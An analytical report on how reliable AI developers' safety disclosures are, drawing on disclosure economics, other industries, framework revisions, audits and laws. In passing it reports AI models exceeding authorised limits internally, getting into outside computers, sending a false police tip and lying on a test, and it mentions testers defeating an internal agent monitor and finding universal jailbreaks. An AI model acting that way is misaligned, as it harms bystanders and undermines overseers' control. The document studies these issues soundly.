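*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) set out the argument, and another economist, Paul Milgrom, made it the same year. Suppose ten developers run the same safety test and score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Each can publish its score or withhold it, but none can publish a false score, because outsiders would check it. If a developer withholds its score, readers who know nothing else about it expect the average, 55, so the five developers with 60 or more gain by publishing.

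Readers then conclude that any developer still silent scored 50 or less, which lowers the expected score of the silent developers to 30. Now the developers with 40 and 50 gain by publishing, and the expected score for the rest falls to 20. The developer with 30 publishes next, then the one with 20. Only the worst developer has no reason to publish, and readers can work out its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

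*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on health care, education and finance, found that in practice companies often keep quiet. Unravelling requires that publishing is cheap and that outsiders can check the claims. Readers must also know that the company has a result, agree on which results are good, and be suspicious enough of silence.

A silent AI developer may not have run the test. *Certification Design with Common Values* describes a 1985 result by the economist Ronald Dye, who showed that sellers with bad results can then hide among sellers with no results. Add ten developers that never ran the test to the ten in the example, and suppose that readers expect an untested model to score 55. The four developers that scored 40 or less now do better by keeping quiet, because readers can't tell them from the untested ones and expect an average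 score of about 46 from the silent group. The AI market is close to this example. In the 2025 index, 25 of the 30 agents had no published safety results from their developers, and outsiders can't tell which of them the developers had tested.

A developer can also run its tests and still be unsure whether a model needs stricter safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with such safeguards before it had worked out whether the model needed them.

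Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in a laboratory whether people are suspicious enough when others withhold information. One player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who then had to act. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the second players to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many of the second players were not sceptical enough about the missing information unless they got repeated feedback.

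Even a moderate number of trusting readers can stop the unravelling. In the example of the ten tested developers, if half of all readers treat silence as uninformative and expect a score of 55, a developer that scored 30 or less and cares about its readers' average opinion will stay silent. The three silent developers averaged 20, but readers on average expect 37.5.

Professional buyers may be warier than players in a simple game, but they rarely get the feedback that made those players more sceptical. A hospital that buys a model almost never learns what an unpublished test found. Readers may not even know that a test exists, as in the five-test example, where leaving out one failure did so much damage.

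Customers also disagree about what counts as good news. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) showed that when buyers want different things, a company may withhold information about a good product even if disclosure costs nothing. For example, a high score on a hacking test may attract a security company that wants a model with that skill but worry a school that doesn't.

Outsiders can only partly check claims about AI. Anyone with an account can question a released model, but outsiders can't inspect its training, test unreleased versions, or watch how staff use models internally. In November 2026, some users complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning research. According to *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company didn't degrade such answers when the model was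 in use, but had limited some AI research skills while training Fable 5.2. The users could see that the help was poor, but they couldn't have found out about the training themselves.

Publishing safety research can also have drawbacks. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists some respectable reasons for keeping it private. Publishing may teach attackers how to defeat a safeguard, or help a competitor build a better model. These reasons are weaker for a test score than for a method, but they make it easier for a company to explain why it hasn't published.

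Only one of the conditions, that publishing is cheap, comes close to holding for most AI safety results, and even that one has exceptions. So we shouldn't expect AI developers to disclose bad results just because readers could, in theory, punish them for silence.

### Drugs, drinks, security software and AI

The table compares AI developers with three kinds of seller whose safety information researchers have studied. The entries are generalisations, and each has exceptions.

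| | AI developers | Drug makers | Alcohol producers | Security vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they sell | Access to models and agents | Medicines | Drinks | Protection against attacks |
| Who bears the harm | Users, but also people who never bought anything | Mainly patients | Drinkers, their families and unborn children | Customers and the people whose data they hold |
| Who can test the product | Anyone, for a released model; only the developer, for training and internal use | Regulators and well-funded researchers | Any researcher with health data | Customers and independent testers |
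| How fast it changes | Within months | Slowly after approval | Hardly at all | Constantly, though many basic flaws are old |
| Liability for harm | Unsettled | High | Limited | Often limited by contract |
| Agreed standard of truth | For some abilities, but not for severe risks | Controlled trials | Expert reviews of cancer and other harms | For known flaws, less so for priorities |

People who rely on AI developers' safety guidance are at a particular disadvantage because a new model can come out before outsiders have finished reviewing the last one. Merck sold Vioxx for five years, and by the end several trials had measured its effect on the heart. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, on 7 April 2026. The research group Epoch AI published a careful review of the evidence on 11 June, two days after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. Epoch AI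 thought its conclusions should hold for the newer model, but most of its evidence was about the old one.

The victims of an AI accident may not be customers. For example, Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, who had not bought anything from the company. People who take a medicine have an obvious reason to read the leaflet, but a company choosing a model has less reason to worry about harm to strangers, and so less reason to penalise a developer that doesn't mention that harm. Drinks companies are in a similar position with harm to unborn children, which may partly explain why their pregnancy pages were so poor.

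Dranove and Jin explain that experience and brand names usually help buyers judge quality, but work badly when buyers can't link a failure to a defect. A hospital patient, for example, can't tell whether the staff caused a bad outcome. For the same reason, hospitals almost never offer warranties, which could otherwise be a convincing sign of quality because they cost the seller of a bad product more. Someone who comes to harm after following a chatbot's advice also has difficulty telling whether the advice was to blame.

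AI also lacks an outside standard for the most serious risks. When Éduc'alcool denied that moderate drinking causes breast cancer, critics could compare the claim with decades of expert reviews. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes, so the absolute risk from a model is hard to quantify, as Williams and colleagues note. Developers often design the tests as well as the product. For example, the measures Epoch AI combined to judge hacking ability included a set of simulated networks built by OpenAI and a test of financial software created by Anthropic.

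### When danger helps to sell

An AI developer can gain from describing its product as dangerous, because the ability that makes a model dangerous often makes it useful too. For example, a model that can break into a company's network can also show the company which weaknesses to fix. Brewers, by contrast, don't advertise beer by saying that it causes cancer. Security vendors also benefit from fear, but they warn about attacks by other people rather than dangers from their own products.

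Warnings may also lead to rules that a large company can afford to follow more easily than its rivals can. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" (shaping rules to suit itself) "based on fear-mongering". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Later that month Amodei (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the company believed in "speaking honestly about risks and benefits".

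A company's call for regulation can't settle this argument, since a company that sincerely fears its product would ask for it too. Checking whether the danger is real is more useful, and Mythos Preview offers the best opportunity so far. Anthropic announced "a leap" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, and limited the model to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who suspected the model was "overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate it for themselves. The think tank IAPS took the warnings seriously, and its *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* told policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk that needed urgent action.

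Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that the announcement had grouped together, finding a flaw and exploiting it. A successful attack needs both. Finding a flaw means noticing, for example, a line of code that lets someone corrupt a computer's memory. Exploiting it means working out the exact input that corrupts the memory in a way that helps an attacker, such as by letting them run their own program.

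The evidence supports Anthropic on exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Because these intervals overlap, the gap between the two models is less certain than the gap between Mythos Preview and the trend. Much of the jump came from tests that Anthropic did not control. The British government's AI Security Institute also ran its own tests and called the model "a step up" from earlier ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

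Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. They were right that the two were close in capability, but Anthropic had given its partners a much stronger version in April. Two versions with the same name are confusing even when outsiders have results for both, and outsiders have no results for most unreleased versions.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so people were searching much harder. If spending rose 3.6-fold, that alone could explain the May figure, even if Mythos Preview found no more flaws per dollar than an older model.

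The code of curl, software that many programs use to transfer data, was a stricter test because its maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools, though curl had been searched unusually thoroughly. A startup called AISLE also claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

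Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws in practice, and that its advantages there were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and the same unsearched code could measure the gain directly.

Anthropic's warning was therefore substantially true, but broader than the public evidence justified. It's hard to explain the restricted release as pure marketing, since Anthropic turned away customers who would have paid for the model. But the $100 million in credits cost the company less than the same amount in cash would have, and the restrictions brought it a great deal of publicity. Anthropic may have been motivated by both safety and marketing.

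Developers have an incentive to advertise dangers that make a model look powerful, but not failures that make it look bad, such as hallucinations or harmful advice to a child. If commercial interest matters, we should expect developers to be more open about hacking than about everyday failures, and Mamirov and colleagues did find the largest gaps in documentation on deception, hallucinations and child safety. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf similarly complains that Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing chatbots. But looking dangerous can't be much of an advantage for most companies, because only four of the 13 in the transparency index had published any risk results at release.

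### Rivals, investors and the pressure to reassure

Developers also have good reasons to play risks down. Safeguards take time and money, and if a company admits its model needs more of them, a rival may release first.

Some companies account for this pressure in their safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with a framework in October 2025 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) considered the risk from their models relative to competitors' models. In the clearest version, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promises to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Meta's threshold instead depends on whether its model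 would "uniquely enable" a threat, so Meta's model could stay below it if a similar model existed elsewhere.

Clauses that make a developer's commitments depend on what others do became more common as frameworks matured. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments, but Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. The first versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks had no such clause. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed one sentence about depending on what others do, but it still allows weaker security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. Zhu's study of revisions found that, since February 2026, Anthropic's main promise to pause training has also depended on Anthropic having a significant lead.

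The reasoning behind the clauses is sometimes sound. If a criminal can already get the same help from a rival's model, one more safeguard may achieve little. But the reasoning fails for harms that grow with the number of users. Suppose a chatbot's health advice harms one user in a million with strict safeguards and ten in a million with loose ones. A rival with 10 million users and loose safeguards will harm 100 people. A company with 100 million users and strict safeguards will also harm 100, but if it loosens its safeguards to match the rival's, it will harm 1,000.

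A company using such a clause must also judge the rival's model and safeguards correctly. Williams and colleagues point out that it may have to rely on public documents in which the rival may exaggerate the model's performance and leave out some of the safeguards. If one developer boasts about a dangerous new ability, another could use that as an excuse to loosen its own protections. Few sellers in other industries have this option; an airline, for example, could hardly ask a regulator for weaker safety rules because a competitor had a worse safety record.

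Selling shares gives a company another reason to sound reassuring, because investors want growth. Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). But investors can sue a company that hides a risk, so share prospectuses tend to contain long lists of warnings, much as drug makers list every side effect. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Such a warning protects the company but doesn't specify how likely the danger is or which model might cause it.

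The day before trading began, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, campaigners for a pause in AI development and a leading advocate of speeding it up. The signatories said that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself, and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company".

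*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the center's three specific charges: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The February change is documented. The signatories' claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is only partly right, because the company announced the retreat openly but left many of the changes out of its summary.

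The lobbying charge conflicts with Sacks's picture of a company that agitates for regulation. Both could be true if Anthropic supports rules in general but opposes those that would cost it most, but neither accusation is evidence for the other. The number and fame of the signatories don't settle the matter, because few of them can have seen the company's internal records. They also didn't claim that Anthropic's competitors are safer. The Future of Life Institute, whose founder Max Tegmark signed the statement, had graded Anthropic above its competitors in July.

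An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially. In September, City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported a more specific reply to a departing researcher, in which the company claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and cited its testing and its scaling policy. That claim may well be true, but safeguards can be better than competitors' and still be inadequate. The critics also object mainly to what Anthropic does rather than to the accuracy of its warnings, which they rely on to argue that it should not be building the technology.

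### Does a safety mission make a company more candid?

AI developers may plausibly be more honest about risk than a brewer or a drug company. Nolan reports that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 mainly because they thought OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously enough, and that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. People who join a company for such reasons may object to a misleading report, or resign and explain why. A company with a reputation for candour also has more to lose if someone catches it hiding a problem.

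Staff do sometimes speak out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", according to Public Citizen, a consumer group. He pointed to incidents in which AI systems had got into outside computers, but both companies had already disclosed such incidents in July, so his resignation drew attention to the problem but gave the public little new information to check. Departing staff also need to be free to talk. Until complaints in 2024 made them stop, both OpenAI and Anthropic used some severance agreements that barred criticism.

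The influence of the early staff may be fading. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reports, in milder terms than its headline, that Amodei worried new recruits were not there for the mission.

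Research priorities offer a rough test of whether values or commercial interest matter more to AI developers. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their makers. None was about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, and only one was about deliberately creating small examples of misbehaviour to study. This pattern seems to reflect commercial interest. But 19 papers were about understanding the inner workings of models, which has a less immediate payoff, so profit may not explain everything. The data are also old, and a company can do excellent safety research and still write a misleading system card. Delaney and colleagues left company values out of their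 analysis, partly because they expected profit to matter more as the stakes grew.

A better test of candour is whether a company volunteers facts that make its product look neither powerful nor safe. Anthropic's report of the false police tip meets this test, because a model's invented memory of a murder suspect gives customers no reason to buy it. The drinks companies' pages on breast cancer contain no comparable disclosure.

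Anthropic did less well when someone else chose the questions. In August, US congressman Greg Casar wrote to the company about the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he asked for or fully answered most of his questions. He said it had not disclosed how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits. This is Casar's account, and Anthropic disclosed further incidents five weeks later. But outsiders can't count how often models exceed their limits inside the company, so for now they depend on Anthropic to publish the number.

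## Do reporting rules, outside testing and law make self-reports more reliable?

A law could require Anthropic to publish how often its internal models exceed their limits, and an outside auditor could check the count. Governments and professional bodies have tried both in other fields, along with cheaper measures such as asking advisers to declare their interests. The evidence is strongest for changing who hires the auditors, while declarations may sometimes make advice worse.

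### Declaring an interest

The usual first response to a conflict of interest is to make people declare it, so that their audience can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that this can backfire. They ran a game in which students guessed the value of jars of coins. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results.

Some of the 147 students were advisers, who examined each jar closely and suggested a value. The others were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then guessed its value. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but in the other two they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers told the estimators about this conflict in only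 one of those two groups.

| What the advisers earned more for | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess | Estimator's average error | Estimator's pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High guesses, not declared | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High guesses, declared | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

When the advisers' conflict of interest was disclosed, they exaggerated by another $4. The estimators allowed for some of this but not enough, and their errors grew. Their average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right only because guesses that were too high cancelled out those that were too low. The drop in their pay was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

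Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once their audience has been warned, or they may exaggerate because they expect the audience to discount their advice. Audiences also find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down made no significant difference.

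The coin game had a flaw. Students tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain therefore ran a second study with 261 people, using the prices of local houses, which people judged more accurately. The houses had sold for about $190,000. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 on average when the conflict was secret and $255,394 when they had to disclose it.

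Other researchers have found that declarations reduce bias when advisers have a reputation to protect or when clients can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so any figure outside it was an obvious lie. Real advisers can usually deny that they misled anyone, and many sincerely believe their biased advice. Cain is defending his own work, but the distinction between claims that can be disproved and claims that can be explained away is useful for judging AI developers' reports. Testers could disprove a reported 0.21% success rate for attacks, but a developer that calls its model "inherently resilient" could defend the phrase after almost any result.

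Deck and Tracy argue in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that compulsory declarations may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition is less likely to help with AI safety, since customers can rarely tell which developer gave the more honest warning. Readers can already see who wrote a system card, so declarations matter more for outside evaluators and academics, whose links to a developer may not be visible.

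A declaration can also make readers distrust good evidence. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigour and stated funding source. NEJM Clinician reports that doctors trusted rigorous trials more, but that company funding made them less willing to believe a trial or prescribe the drug, however rigorous the trial was. The researchers argued that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility" (quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center, 2012).

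Some discount is reasonable, though, because the company may have left other trials unpublished. But if every company trial gets the same discount, a company gains little by registering its trials and publishing them all. The experiment may also exaggerate doctors' suspicion. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the 269 doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures.

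### Registering tests in advance

Researchers register a trial by stating publicly, before it starts, what they will measure and which result matters most. This makes it harder to measure many things and report only the best result. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure. If a trial has ten independent measures, the drug's chance of appearing to help on at least one is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

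The most striking evidence for registration comes from large heart trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 of them. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials also found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If researchers could have chosen the main outcome after seeing the results, the success rate might have barely fallen.

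Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Tougher comparisons do not explain the difference, since 64% of the later trials used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Company influence should have pushed the later results towards showing a benefit, since 23 of those 25 trials had company money or free medicines. Improvements in ordinary heart care are harder to rule out, and would have left a new treatment less room to help. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials.

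The trials' main outcomes also changed. In the published list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials, but only four of the 25 later ones, had a main outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which is often easier to improve than survival. This can't explain most of the fall in successes, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, successes fell from seven of 14 to one of 21. Registration remains a plausible cause, but it began at the same time as the other changes, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim to have separated their effects.

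Studies that compare registered and unregistered trials from the same period find much smaller differences. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,122 trials published in December 2012. Registered trials were 13% less likely than unregistered ones to report positive findings (ratio 0.87, interval 0.78 to 0.98). Company-funded trials showed no sign of an effect (ratio 1.03), but the interval of 0.79 to 1.36 is too wide to rule one out. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found positive results in 58% of acupuncture trials registered in advance and 51% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

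Late registration may hide some of the benefit of registering trials. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) found that 225 of 322 trials were registered, but only 74 of them before the trial began. Another 54 were registered after the main data had been collected, when researchers could already have seen the results. Trials without advance registration tended to show larger benefits, but again this could be chance. Practice has since improved, at least in some specialties. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found that 69% of 362 trials in journals on digestive and liver disease were registered in advance. Overall, the evidence suggests that registration reduces exaggeration, but by far less than the drop from 57% to 8% would imply.

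There appears to be no public register of AI safety tests like the ones for drug trials. Before testing a model, a developer could file a plan with an outside body that names the model version, the tests and the results that would trigger stronger safeguards. If the developer later reported passing four tests, readers could check whether the plan had included a fifth.

Registration would be easier to cheat in AI than in medicine. A drug company can't quietly run a large trial before registering it, because that takes years and thousands of patients. Many AI tests take hours, so a developer could try them privately and register only those the model is likely to pass. The outside body could prevent some of this by keeping part of the test secret until the developer had registered.

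### Checklists for system cards

A reporting standard lists the details that a published study should include. The best-known one for medical trials, CONSORT, dates from 1996. In Kaplan and Irvin's sample, reporting improved after the standard appeared but remained incomplete. Only five of the 30 trials from before 2000 had a diagram accounting for every patient, which CONSORT recommends, compared with 14 of the 25 later trials. All 25 later trials named their main outcome, up from 23 of the 30 earlier ones.

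McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose similar reporting rules for tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under STREAM, a developer should report, for example, the number of questions, the model version tested, the number of runs, and how well human experts did. It should also state what results would have changed its conclusion, whether it registered these in advance, and whether anyone disagreed about what the actual results meant.

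One of the most important items to report is whether safeguards were active during the test. Suppose a model could correctly answer 70% of a set of dangerous questions, but its safeguards make it refuse half of the questions at random. It will score 35%. A reader who doesn't know about the refusals may think the model lacks the knowledge, but someone who bypassed the safeguards could get twice as many correct answers.

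Readers also need to know how a developer has changed a familiar test. When testing its o3 model, OpenAI deliberately made a public biology test harder and more realistic by replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. Readers could no longer compare the score with results from the original version unless they knew exactly what had changed.

Publishing some details could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give these to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body in the system card. This is better than leaving the details out without explanation and asking readers to trust the developer, provided the body sees enough to judge.

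STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so a useless test could get full marks if the developer described it thoroughly. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the scoring with an invented report, so their example can't show how real system cards would score.

Some evidence suggests that when a reporting format is easy to adopt and its demanding parts are optional, developers use it but disclose little about safety. Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, has a standard format for model cards, but developers can skip the sections on bias, risks and limitations. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, checked the platform's 500 most-downloaded models. All but two had a card and 75% had fields on safety, but the safety text was often a general disclaimer with no tests or observed failures.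 Within the sample, popular models were no better documented than less popular ones, so user demand had apparently not led developers to fill the gaps.

### Auditors the company doesn't choose

An outside audit should catch false reports, but companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether changing this arrangement makes auditors more honest in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire an auditor every year.

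Under the existing system, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Yet many plants paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost. When independent technicians measured the pollution again, they found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

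The researchers randomly chose half of the 473 plants for a new system. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. An auditor who gave false readings on ten separate visits had about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of being rechecked on at least one.

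Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, to about 6% of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants also polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties.

This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because the researchers assigned plants at random and measured the truth independently. But they introduced all four changes together, so they can't say which mattered most. A government that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller benefit. An honest audit is also less useful if nobody acts on it, and the Gujarat regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity.

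AI developers already let some outsiders test their safety measures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers unreleased versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks" that work on many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

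These outsiders found real problems, so access is worth having. Government testers also have public budgets, so they don't need to please a paying client. But testers who rely on a developer's goodwill for access may still hesitate to embarrass it, even if it doesn't pay them. The developer can also limit what testers see. For a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered its questions. This was useful, but METR still depended on what Anthropic had chosen to record.

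An AI version of the Gujarat system would need a regulator to assign the testers, a levy on developers to pay them, and a second team to repeat a random share of the tests. Developers would have to keep an exact copy of each model so that the second team could test the same version. The hardest part would be deciding what counts as a pass, because pollution readings can be compared with a legal limit, but there is no agreed limit for how much a model may help with a cyberattack.

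### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice both require developers to report on severe risks. The table gives their main reporting rules.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act |
| Main computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations in training | 10²⁵ operations in training |
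| Safety framework | The developer publishes it and must follow it | The developer gives it to the EU's AI Office |
| Internal use of models | Quarterly risk summaries to the state | Described in the report on each model |
| Revisions | New text and a justification published within 30 days of a material change | Each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog giving how and why the framework changed |
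| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect at the start of 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The ban could cover a true statement that misleads by omission. But it doesn't cover everyday dangers, such as a chatbot's bad advice to a child, which are left to general consumer law. As training becomes more efficient, developers can also build equally capable models with less computing power, and some of those models may fall below the computing thresholds and so not be covered.

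The Californian fine is tiny for the largest companies. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, it would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. A fine of 3% of turnover would be about $600 million. But an official finding that a company misled the public could cost it more than the fine, especially if investors or customers then sued.

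There is little evidence so far that these laws have made reports more reliable. Under Zhu's strict standard, companies failed to clearly announce 60% of the changes in three framework revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in five revisions after it. Eight revisions are too few, though, to show that the law had no effect.

### Promises that are easy to keep

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, and alleges that several companies broke their own rules. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for hacking ability. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself at that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods. Two outside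 critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear.

The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that further tests had confirmed Deep Think was safe. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model, which is plausible but unproven.

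The allegation against xAI is that it broke its own limit on lying. Its August 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Readers can judge this defence more easily than the other two because xAI had published both the limit and the score, which is a good reason for these documents to include numbers.

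Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks also give companies a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes and kept its more detailed scaling policy voluntary. Gallagher criticizes the legal document for defining levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If so, an auditor could correctly report that Anthropic had complied, and readers would still learn almost nothing about whether its models were safe.

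Strict commitments can also distort the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could force a costly slowdown. He doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but his account implies that companies could, in principle, report test results more honestly under weaker commitments. Outsiders would then learn more about the danger but have less assurance that companies would act on it.

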